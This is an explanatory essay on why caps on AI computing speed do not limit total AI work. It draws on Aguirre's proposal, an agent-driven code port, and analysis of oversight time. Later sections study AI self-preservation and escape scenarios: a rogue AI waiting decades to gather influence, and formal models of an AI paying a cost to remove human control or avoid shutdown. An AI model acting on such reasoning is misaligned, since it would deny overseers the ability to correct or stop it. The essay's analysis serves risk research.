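# Why limits on AI computing speed do not limit total AI work

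## What a limit on computing speed restricts

A proposed limit on computing speed would cap the number of arithmetic operations an AI system may perform each second, in the hope of keeping very capable systems slow enough for people to supervise. The best-known version is in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

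A rule of this kind, called a rate cap, slows a system down but does not limit the total work it can do, because a slow system that keeps running keeps adding to its results. Aguirre's proposal pairs the rate cap with a total cap of 10^27 operations on the computation behind any one AI output. People who worry about AI have quite different views on what the rate cap contributes by itself.

### Operations and operations per second

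The unit of computation in AI is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers at some fixed precision. FLOP measure an amount of computation and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The two are easy to confuse, partly because some papers, such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write the speed as "FLOPS". People in the field use "compute" to mean computation as a resource.

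AI systems use compute in two phases. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the very large set of numbers that makes up a neural network until the network performs its task well. In inference, someone runs the finished network to produce outputs, such as an answer or a page of code. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 x 10^25 FLOP, according to the estimate Aguirre cites. He calculates that everyone on Earth, doing one sum every five seconds without a break, would need around a billion years to match the training of a large model.

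An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Each step requires inference, so hardware speed limits how fast the agent can think and act, and a rate cap would reduce that speed.

Lawmakers have so far focused on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three sets of rules that do so: the EU's AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP; a US executive order, since revoked, that required reports above 10^26 FLOP; and the UK's emerging code of practice, which has no statutory force. None of the three places any obligation on inference.

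The gap matters because a developer can use more inference to make up for some of the compute it did not use in training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites earlier work suggesting that ten times more inference on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the main phase of training. On that basis, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below both numerical thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if its operator used ten thousand times more inference. Ord adds that many techniques for using extra inference stop helping well before that point, although developers were quickly finding better ones.

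### The cap and how it would work

The chapter "How to not build AGI" in *Keep the Future Human* calls on every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to impose a hard limit on the compute rate of AI outputs. The limit would start at 10^20 FLOP/s, and authorities could adjust it later. Operators would also have to report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in speed. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s, very roughly, with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running inference, or with 100 of its newer B200 chips, which together cost about $5 million. By that estimate, the cap would correspond to roughly 100,000 H100s working on a single system.

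What counts as a single system depends on the definition, which Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give in three steps:

1. Take one output of an AI model and trace back every computation that could have changed it. The trace includes training, the preparation of data, and the work of any other AI model whose output fed into this one. It stops wherever a human made a significant change to the input.
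2. Add up those computations. The sum is the Output Compute.
3. Take the compute used to produce the next output and divide it by the time between the two outputs. The result is the Inference Compute Rate, and the rate cap applies to this number.

The compute used to train the model cancels out in the third step because it is included in the total for both outputs. If a system uses 6 x 10^21 FLOP on its next output and delivers it one minute after the last, its rate is 10^20 FLOP/s, which is exactly the cap. For a single network running steadily, Aguirre accepts the simpler approximation that the rate is about equal to the total speed of the computers doing the inference.

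Under this definition, agents that build on each other's outputs share one trace, so their compute counts together. But an operator with enough chips could run many copies at once, each within the cap, if the copies never exchange anything and so have separate traces.

Aguirre would build the speed limit into the chips themselves. Phones already contain hardware that lets them run only approved system software and makes them useless to a thief, and he would put similar features into AI chips. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, could then set conditions on their use. One way to limit speed is to let each chip exchange data only with a fixed list of other chips, which restricts the size of a connected cluster and therefore its maximum speed. In Aguirre's example of how a government might introduce the scheme, any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would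 also need regular permission from a remote governor, who would receive data on its activity. Any model that broke either cap would fall into the highest risk tier, where training and deployment are prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap.

Aguirre believes existing chips have what a first version needs, though he expects a robust long-term system to require changes to later generations. He also concedes that limiting compute is an imprecise way to control AI. A limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society, he writes, unless the limit is quite low. He proposes the two caps together for the narrower aim of preventing a runaway to "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability.

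Few other proposals include a speed limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways to verify them. Four specify compute thresholds of any kind, and only two, Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set a strict limit in FLOP/s. The limit in *A Narrow Path* is 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times stricter than Aguirre's.

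### Why the total keeps growing

The amount of useful work a system has done since it started, its cumulative work, follows from a short formula:

**cumulative work = useful work per FLOP × FLOP/s, added up over time**

In symbols, with e for useful work per FLOP, r for the rate in FLOP/s and T for the time the system has been running:

W(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e(t) · r(t) dt

A rate cap limits r but not T. If e stays constant and the system runs at the cap R, then W = e × R × T, which grows for as long as T does. The cap does restrict what the system can finish by a fixed date, because it can use at most R × T FLOP by then. Without a deadline, a task that needs C FLOP takes C ÷ R seconds. A stricter cap makes the task take longer, but the time is finite for any cap above zero.

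The waits are short at the speeds under discussion. The table assumes a system that runs at the full rate without interruption.

| Rate | Where the figure comes from | FLOP in one year | Time to perform GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre's reporting line | 3.2 x 10^25 | 231 days |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Limit in *A Narrow Path* | 3.2 x 10^26 | 23 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre's rate cap | 3.2 x 10^27 | 2.3 days |

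A system running at Aguirre's cap would therefore take roughly 56 hours to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required, and could do so about 158 times a year. Even a system at the reporting line would take under eight months. These figures compare only the number of operations, because a system running inference uses them to answer questions or write code, not to train a new GPT-4.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of limit in similar terms. A "FLOP cap" restricts how many operations an actor may use in a given period, while a "hardware cap" restricts its computing capacity, which regulators could measure as the combined speed of its AI chips. Only the FLOP cap sets an allowance that an actor can use up.

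The weak point of the formula is e, because the amount of work done per FLOP varies. Aguirre estimates, "very, very roughly", that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does. For o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, he estimates about 10^20 FLOP/s to match human pace on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. The compute needed to keep up with a person can therefore differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the model and the task. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, which raises e, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive each year.

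Useful work per FLOP can fall as well. An agent that loses track of its task, or repeats work it has already done, keeps using FLOP without adding to the total. The formula gives unlimited work only if e stays above some minimum for as long as the agent runs, and that depends on how agents behave in practice.

### One project at two speeds

A software project from May 2026 illustrates the formula. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner is an interested party because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

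Sumner ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 11 days. Each workflow was a loop in which one agent did a piece of the work, two others looked for mistakes in it, and their corrections were then applied. With 64 agents working in parallel, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak. None of this first draft worked. The agents then worked through about 16,000 errors from the compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, and then through the failures in Bun's own test suite.

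According to Anthropic (2026), the new version passed every existing test before Sumner merged it, and 19 faults that surfaced afterwards have all been fixed. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that people now use the result. He searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely quotes Sumner's guess that the same job by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

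Suppose a cap had made the agents' computation ten times slower, a slowdown factor (k) of 10. If the port's duration depended only on computing speed, it would have taken 110 days and produced the same code. That is still less than a third of the year Sumner allows for three engineers. The agents would take as long as the engineers at a k of about 33, and three years at k = 100.

The estimate of 110 days for k = 10 is too long, because the model's computation was not always the bottleneck. A single slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes. The compiler took minutes per run, so Sumner did not have the agents run it while they were writing. Some tests took more than a minute each, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. For most of the 11 days, Sumner was also reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.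 A cap on AI compute would not lengthen delays from disks, compilers and tests. If, for illustration, such delays had taken up half of the 11 days, a tenfold slowdown in the model's computation would have stretched the project to about 60 days.

A cap would also have to be far stricter than Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s to slow this project at all. Anthropic counted 5.9 billion input tokens (fragments of words), excluding those the system had stored from earlier, and 690 million output tokens. Aguirre uses a figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for the original GPT-4. That is probably much too high, since the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token gives less than one trillion for a model with 400 billion parameters. Even at Aguirre's figure, the port would have used about 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP, or an average of 4 x 10^18 FLOP/s over the 11 days, which is one twenty-fifth of the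 cap. Fable 5 may need more compute per token than GPT-4 did, but a job that would have occupied three engineers for a year probably still fits well under the cap.

### Four views of what a speed limit achieves

Whether waiting 110 days for a result instead of 11 helps depends on what the agents are doing and what people do in the meantime. One view is that speed is the main danger, because nobody can correct AI that acts and improves faster than institutions can follow. Others reply that slow agents are still dangerous, since their cumulative work keeps growing and a harmful project would simply finish later. A less worried view is that slow agents would achieve little, because they would drift off course or people would stop them before they got far. Some people support the cap for the practical reason that it gains time, which they see as its only benefit.

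Five questions divide these views:

- Which harms would still outrun people's response time, meaning the time they need to notice a problem, decide what to do and act?
- Would AI research go on speeding itself up under a cap?
- Can slow agents build up money, computing power and influence?
- How long can an agent stay on course before its extra running time stops producing anything useful?
- Would governments and developers use the time they gained?

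## The case that speed is the danger

Supporters of a rate cap argue that a fast enough AI system can finish acting before anyone has decided how to respond.

### A mind that runs faster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its usual name, "speed superintelligence", in *Superintelligence* (2014). Such a system can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. It need not have any insight that a person lacks. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom calculates that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, and the outside world would seem nearly frozen to it.

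Bostrom also sorts the possible paths from human-level AI to superintelligence by how much time they leave for a response. If the change takes decades, governments can negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. If it takes months or years, they can use the institutions they already have but cannot build new ones. If it takes minutes, hours or days, people can do little beyond simple actions planned in advance. He thought the slow path was unlikely.

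One of the control methods he considered is similar to a rate cap. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists it as "stunting", which means running the AI on inferior hardware.

### Aguirre's reasons for a cap

*Keep the Future Human* argues that the two caps together can "likely" prevent runaway superintelligence, because the only known way to build powerful general AI takes enormous amounts of computation on chips that are scarce and easy to count. Aguirre wants the caps to stop AI from becoming too powerful and from "operating too quickly". He expects that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, and that AI able to do AI research as well as humans would probably set off runaway superintelligence.

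He estimates that the rate cap would hold a system like o3 to roughly human speed on visual puzzles, while many copies of a model like GPT-4 could together still process text at 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed. The cap therefore mainly restrains systems that use a lot of computation for each step of thought. Those are probably the more capable systems, but computation per step is only a rough guide to capability.

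Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), says more about the mismatch in speed. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of the company. In what feels to the executive like one eight-hour day, each employee puts in 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes what follows. The staff mean well, but waiting for the executive holds everything up, so they find ways around the executive and gradually take the decisions themselves. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and he finds the analogy "quite persuasive".)

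Nobody in this story rebels, and Aguirre intends the argument to hold even for AI whose goals are exactly what its makers wanted. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Each of these takes a person time. A fiftyfold slowdown would make the executive and the company run at the same speed, but it would not remove the gaps in complexity and depth of thought that Aguirre also describes. *Control Inversion* recommends no policy, so the proposal to address the mismatch with a cap comes from the earlier essay.

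*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that if everything in a society sped up equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. But people and institutions do not speed up along with technology. The paper compares this to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is about a tenth of normal waking time, so slowing the technology tenfold would restore the full day.

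### When people are too slow

Speed matters when an agent can finish a harmful sequence of actions in less than the response time, counting both from the first sign that someone could notice. Let c be the time the agent spends computing, d the time it spends on everything else, such as waiting for a file transfer or a delivery, and H the response time. The agent finishes first if

c + d < H

A cap with slowdown factor k stretches only the computing part, so the condition becomes

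kc + d < H

People catch up once k reaches (H − d) ÷ c.

Suppose an agent with access to a company's systems could destroy the company's records in one hour, and the staff need a day to notice, decide what to do and cut off the access. If the agent computes for the whole hour, slowing its computing by a factor of k = 24 gives the staff enough time. If it spends half the hour waiting for other machines, which are not slowed, then at k = 24 it still destroys the records in 12.5 hours, and the staff have enough time only at k = 47.

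The necessary slowdown depends heavily on what people have to do in response. In the table, the one-hour sequence stays the same while the response time varies. The first two response times are illustrative, and the third is Aguirre's figure for how long the EU's AI Act took to go from proposal to taking effect.

| Response | Response time | k if the agent computes for the full hour | k if it computes for half the hour |
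|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cut off an agent's access | 1 day | 24 | 47 |
| Several organisations agree on emergency measures | 1 week | 168 | 335 |
| Legislators pass a law and bring it into force | 3.5 years | about 30,700 | about 61,400 |

A slowdown that gives a security team the day it needs to respond would barely help a legislature, so the case for a speed cap is much stronger where someone already has the authority and means to intervene.

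Aguirre's cap would also produce a k of 24 only for a system that would otherwise run at 2.4 x 10^21 FLOP/s, the speed of about 2.4 million H100 chips by his conversion. To slow a project the size of the Bun translation by a factor of 24, a government would need a cap about 600 times stricter than his.

Any slowdown also wears off as algorithms become more efficient. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he concedes that a cap would not stay useful for long if the most capable AI followed the same trend. At that pace, a system under a 24-fold slowdown would return to its original speed in about three and a half years.

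The size of d is disputed. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a person with access to a room where time runs faster, and finds surprisingly few uses for it. One reason is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. The essay adds that an AI would avoid most of the person's handicaps or could reduce them, so it could make good use of extra speed.

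*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) is more sceptical. It compares a regular and a superintelligent agent in simulated searches for productive actions. The superintelligent agent was 1.8 times faster when good options were easy to find, and 7.5 times faster when 75% of the options were noise. Its advantage grew because the regular agent wasted more time; the superintelligent agent itself took 12 steps in the easy case and 13 in the hard one. In the real world, many of those steps would be experiments, which take time however fast the agent thinks. This is a reason to doubt that harm requiring new science could happen very fast, but it matters less for an agent that already knows what to do and works entirely through computers.

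Even if an AI finishes before people can intervene, the damage may not last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the failure to intervene as one link in a chain that also includes the spread of the harm and the failure to recover from it. In the example, a company with good backups could respond 23 hours too late and still restore its records the next morning. Speed is most dangerous where people cannot undo the result, and real incidents are the best evidence of how often that happens.

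### More output than people can check

People can also lose control without any single fast attack, because agents produce more work than anyone can review. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that meaningful human control requires, among other conditions, that overseers have time to act while intervention can still change the outcome. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to AI, explains that if information arrives too fast for a controller to react to it, the controller has to predict what the system will do next, and predictions about a complex, fast AI system may be poor.

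Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 software changes a day and its staff can properly check 50. The backlog grows by 950 changes a day. After 30 days it reaches 28,500, which would take the staff 570 days to check.

| Slowdown factor (k) | Changes proposed per day | Growth of backlog per day | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 950 | 28,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
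| 25 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A tenfold slowdown makes the backlog grow more slowly, but it still grows without end. The cap solves the problem only if it brings output below the rate of review, which here requires a slowdown factor k above 20.

In practice the company also needs some spare review capacity, since the table assumes a steady flow. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, the standard formula for a queue with a single reviewing team gives an average time to approval, in days, of 1 ÷ (reviews per day − arrivals per day). If the team can review 50 changes a day, approval takes about two and a half hours on average when 40 arrive each day, and a full day when 49 arrive. When 50 arrive, the average wait grows without limit.

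A weaker cap still helps if the company is willing to release unchecked work. At k = 10, the staff could inspect half of all changes instead of one in twenty. But the company could also hold every change until someone approves it, and then the agents' speed would not matter for safety, however long the queue became. A long queue would make that rule hard to keep, though. *Who Can Say No?* describes skipping the check as a choice, made because there is no time to check during a race.

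### Winning by moving first

Speed could matter even if people notice at once and review everything, because some contests give a lasting advantage to whoever gets ahead. Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", and *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, an advantage that is enough for "complete world domination". *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give its holder a decisive economic and military advantage. The winner could also be an AI itself. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* warns that a more capable newcomer, such as a superintelligent AI, tends to lock in arrangements that the original inhabitants cannot undo.

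Fast progress makes a given lead worth more. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers AI progress that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal 10 to 100 years of industrial history. The conclusion remains tentative because the review acknowledges that a key argument in an earlier version was flawed and offers a replacement.

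A rate cap can remove the lead that a project gets from extra hardware. Suppose two projects must complete the same work, and one computes ten times as fast as the other. The faster project finishes in 10 days and the slower one in 100. If a cap limits both to the slower project's speed, both take 100 days. A project can still lead because it has better methods or started earlier. A project that evades the cap also gains the lead that the cap was meant to prevent.

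However, Bostrom thought the leading project might gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", so slower progress may not be enough. Others doubt that the first mover would win. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating, because they imply a higher risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish competitor. *Control Inversion* concludes that whoever builds superintelligence first would not control it for long, if at all. If these arguments are right, the leading project would lose less than it fears from a cap that everyone observes.

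### Faster defences instead of slower agents

If the problem is a gap between two speeds, people could close it by speeding up the defence. An automated system that detects and blocks the attack on the company's records within a minute would stop the one-hour sequence without a cap.

Organisations already work like this on a small scale. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in as quickly as any individual could, because the company did the thinking months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures. But nobody does any new thinking at the moment of the theft, so a prepared response depends on someone having foreseen the harm.

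A defence against unforeseen harms would need judgement of its own, and people would have to trust it. It would act faster than its supervisors, so they could not correct its mistakes in time either. Putting another machine in charge of it does not obviously help. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI can face the same control problem that people do. A speed cap would also slow defensive systems unless the law exempted them, and any exempt system would be among the fastest in existence.

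Aguirre hopes that trustworthy AI tools will help people govern more powerful AI, provided the tools do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The easiest automated defence to trust is probably one that can only pause things. If a program could only freeze a suspicious process for 24 hours, staff could reverse its errors the next day. The freeze would add 24 hours to d, enough for people to catch up in the example, without slowing any other agent. The program would still have to recognise the process as suspicious before the hour was up.

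## The case that slow agents stay dangerous

A rate cap gives people time to stop an agent that has to act quickly, but it helps less against one that can wait. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a highly advanced AI with hostile intentions might wait years or even decades before openly acting on them. It would use the time to gather resources, knowledge and influence, and since it might never die, it would have little reason to hurry.

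*What if AI is developed only slowly*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly predicts that even gradual development would "very likely be catastrophic". AI would keep improving, while people cannot improve themselves indefinitely to keep up.

Yampolskiy's argument is about an AI that chooses to wait, and the website's is about a slow process of invention. Neither is about a rate cap, so applying them to an agent slowed by law is an inference. Three arguments support it: a slowed agent still thinks equally well, it may lose little by waiting, and long projects often consist mostly of waiting anyway.

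### The same plan, later

Bostrom distinguishes the speed of thought from its quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, his "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than people at ordinary ones. He compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals. He also thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a slow but brilliant system could design a fast one.

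A rate cap limits only speed. The same model, given the same input and number of steps, produces equally good output whether its chips take a minute or a week.

*Slowed ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a proposal in favour of slowing AI down, asks the reader to imagine a plant that produces a theory as good as relativity through very slow biological processes. The plant takes 30 to 40 years, while Einstein took about ten. The proposal treats the delay as a safety measure because people could evaluate the plant's output at their own pace. But the plant still produces the theory, and if it were designing a weapon instead, the extra decades would help only if people could see the design taking shape and understand it.

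*AI alignment via slow substrates early empirical results* tested how slowing an AI affects its play in a game that continues while it responds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played a text version of StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides gather resources and build armies at the same time, against the weakest of the game's built-in players. The test added a delay to each of the model's responses, which normally took about six seconds, without changing the model itself. The model won all ten games at normal speed and all ten at a slowdown setting of k = 2, then nine at k = 3, seven at k = 4, two at k = 5 and none at k = 6. In one game it was losing, it had 12,120 unspent minerals and an army made up entirely of workers.

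The same software can also pause the game while the model thinks, so a delay of any length doesn't put the model at a disadvantage. In an earlier study that used these pauses, the model won 11 of 20 games against a much stronger opponent. Without the pauses, it won no games against that opponent.

Ten games at each speed is a small sample. A commenter on the post also warned that tests like this one could make slowed agents look safer than they are, because nobody had trained the model to play slowly. A slow player that knew its handicap would probably build automatic defences and concentrate on its economy and long-range strategy.

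This argument has two further limits. A cap still restricts what an operator with a deadline can get done, and extra time may not make a weak system capable. The StarCraft post cites a common doubt in the field that chimpanzees would work out relativity even with a million years to think. *If Anyone Builds It*, however, considers it possible that "dumb AIs thinking for a really long time" could do useful AI research. The argument is stronger for an agent that could already form a dangerous plan at full speed.

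### What waiting costs

How much an agent loses from a delay depends partly on its discount rate, which measures how much less it values later results than earlier ones. At a rate of 10% a year, a result that would be worth 100 today is worth 100 ÷ 1.1^10, or about 39, if it comes in ten years. At 0% it is still worth 100, so an agent that does not discount the future loses nothing from the delay itself.

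An agent that waits can still lose the result. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a rule for decisions by animals, people and machines: wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates are equal. Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three sources. The first is impatience. The second, which they consider the most important, is the risk of being unable to collect the reward later because the agent has died or the reward has spoiled. The third is a change in the standard by which the agent measures the reward, as when inflation reduces the value of savings.

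A perfectly patient agent has eliminated only the first. The table adds an illustrative 10% chance each year that the agent permanently loses its opportunity.

| Discount rate | Yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Value after ten years of a result worth 100 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 0% | 39 |
| 0% | 10% | 35 |
| 10% | 10% | 13 |

The patient agent loses slightly more from the risk than the other agent loses from its impatience. *Can the AI afford to wait* gives reasons to think the risk is real. Developers may still be training the AI, and further training could replace its goal with a different one, which would be a catastrophe from the AI's point of view. The AI may also never get another chance to seize power. An AI that understood this might try early, while it was still less capable than it would later become.

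In a simple mathematical model, Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward at every step and may remove human control by paying a one-off cost. Until it does, people shut it down with probability p at each step. The AI values each step at a fraction γ (gamma) of the one before, so the chance of shutdown acts as extra discounting and the combined factor is γ × (1 − p). Taking control is worthwhile if the cost, measured in steps' worth of reward, is below

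C* = γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the AI would give up at most about 49 steps' worth of reward to fight, compared with less than four with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1. So patience makes this AI more willing to fight, but never makes it wait. The attempt always succeeds and always requires giving up the same amount of reward, so the AI either acts at once or never acts. Saklakov notes that delay could be worthwhile if the AI's chances improved with time, or if it had to give up less reward later.

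Yampolskiy's scenario depends on that, since his AI waits in order to become stronger. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* observes that the classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI powerful enough to take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI doesn't need to wait, but waiting makes sense for a weaker one that expects to gain money and influence faster than its risks add up.

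Avoiding shutdown also need not involve harming people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown leads an AI to disempower humanity only if the AI considers full disempowerment necessary to stay switched on.

Under a rate cap, it matters whether the agent's patience is measured in calendar time or in its own steps, and Saklakov's model does not specify which. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents that bargain on behalf of companies. Delay has a real cost to the company, and the company separately sets the agent's level of patience in the agent's instructions.

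Whether an AI discounts by its own steps or by calendar time could decide whether a cap makes it more or less inclined to resist. If the AI with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 is slowed tenfold, people have ten times as long to act between its steps, so the chance of shutdown per step rises from 1% to about 9.6%. If the AI discounts by its own steps, the most reward it would give up to remove human control rises from about 49 steps' worth to about 89. If it discounts by calendar time, the figure falls to about 4. This extension of Saklakov's formula is an inference and relies on the model's crude assumptions, but it shows that a cap could strengthen an agent's motive to resist.

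Researchers have tried to measure how patient current models are, with mixed results. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire about smaller payments now and larger ones later in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of human controls, but still well above zero. The questionnaire counts delays in days, so at a rate of 0.005, the top of the models' range, a payment a year away would lose about 65% of its value.

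*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that choices by OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. Larger models fitted it better, which the paper takes as a sign that they give considerable weight to the future. But people with hyperbolic preferences often plan to wait for a larger reward and then change their minds when a smaller one is near, so an agent with the same preferences might not carry out a ten-year plan.

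The preferences may not be stable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no consistent discounting in most of the models it tested. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a small model deadlines of one to five years and let it choose between an investment that paid out in six months and one that paid out in ten years. About half the time, it chose the ten-year investment, which could not meet the deadline. Several of the most advanced models almost never made this mistake.

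Questions about money are also weak evidence of what an agent will do over months of work. Liang and Xu simulated 9,840 negotiations. Among the factors they varied, the patience set in the instructions explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. An agent's patience may therefore depend more on whoever writes its instructions than on the model.

### Projects that are mostly waiting

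A slowdown also matters less when an agent spends most of a project waiting for people, deliveries or experiments. The sum kc + d, compared earlier with people's response time, is also the total length of a capped project:

**total time = k × thinking time + waiting time**

The formula appears to be unpublished in this form, but it follows from Amdahl's law. A project with one day of computation and 99 days of waiting takes 109 days, not 1,000, when the computation runs ten times slower. The table applies the formula to four projects that would each take 100 days without a cap.

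| Thinking time | Waiting time | Total at k = 10 | Total at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99 days | 109 days | 199 days |
| 10 days | 90 days | 190 days | 1,090 days |
| 50 days | 50 days | 550 days | 5,050 days |
| 100 days | 0 days | 1,000 days | 10,000 days |

The formula assumes that the agent never thinks while it waits. If it does, the total is shorter. In the first project, all ten days of slowed thinking might fit into the 99 days of waiting, in which case the cap would cause no delay.

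Agents that work for companies already have to wait for people, and a cap on computation would not lengthen those waits. Liang and Xu list approval rules, escalation procedures and human sign-off among the controls on commercial purchasing agents.

However, a project of this kind is slow even without a cap. People would have 100 days to notice and stop it, and the cap would give them nine more. Those extra days change the outcome only if people need between 100 and 109 days to respond. The cap makes no difference if they need only 30 days, or if they need a year.

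A cap would also reduce the number of such projects that one agent can handle. An agent that needs one day of thinking for every 100-day project could run about 100 at once. At k = 10, it could run about 11, because each would take 109 days, including ten days of thinking. This reduction would help against thousands of small frauds, but it would do little to prevent a single catastrophic project.

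### Which goals survive a delay

Slowness matters little when a goal is worth about as much whenever the agent reaches it. A mathematical proof is still correct ten years later, and a design for a new weapon still works unless someone has found a defence. Slowness also matters little for goals with a very long horizon. An AI that wanted to control some resource for the next thousand years would lose only 1% of that time by starting ten years late.

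Working for longer does not help a slow agent when its goal has a deadline. An agent that tries to influence an election has failed if it finds the best message a week after the vote, and one that trades on price differences will find that they have disappeared by the time it acts.

The effect of a cap on competitive goals is harder to judge. A capped agent keeps its place among rivals under the same cap, so a goal such as becoming the most influential AI may still be achievable. But it falls behind people, who keep working at their usual speed. Tannira and Bettencourt count an agent's position among its competitors as one of the changing standards that can put an agent at a disadvantage if it waits.

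A slowdown hurts plans that depend on surprise most when they need a lot of thinking. Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of discovering a secret plan. A plan that takes one year has a 95% chance of staying secret. If a tenfold slowdown stretches it to ten years, that chance falls to 60%. An AI that needed two decades, as in Yampolskiy's scenario, would have only a 36% chance of staying hidden. The same slowdown would add nine days to the 100-day project with one day of thinking, raising its risk of discovery by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The risk of discovery would not apply to an agent that gained influence openly by doing work its operators wanted.

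## The case that slow agents would achieve little

An agent that escapes discovery for years can still fail through its own mistakes. If long projects nearly always go wrong at some point, a capped agent that runs for a decade may achieve no more than one that runs for a month. Some sceptics add that even a faultless agent would have to wait for tests, customers and public bodies.

### A half-life for agents

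The argument from mistakes relies on data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues gave agents 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and compared the results with how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

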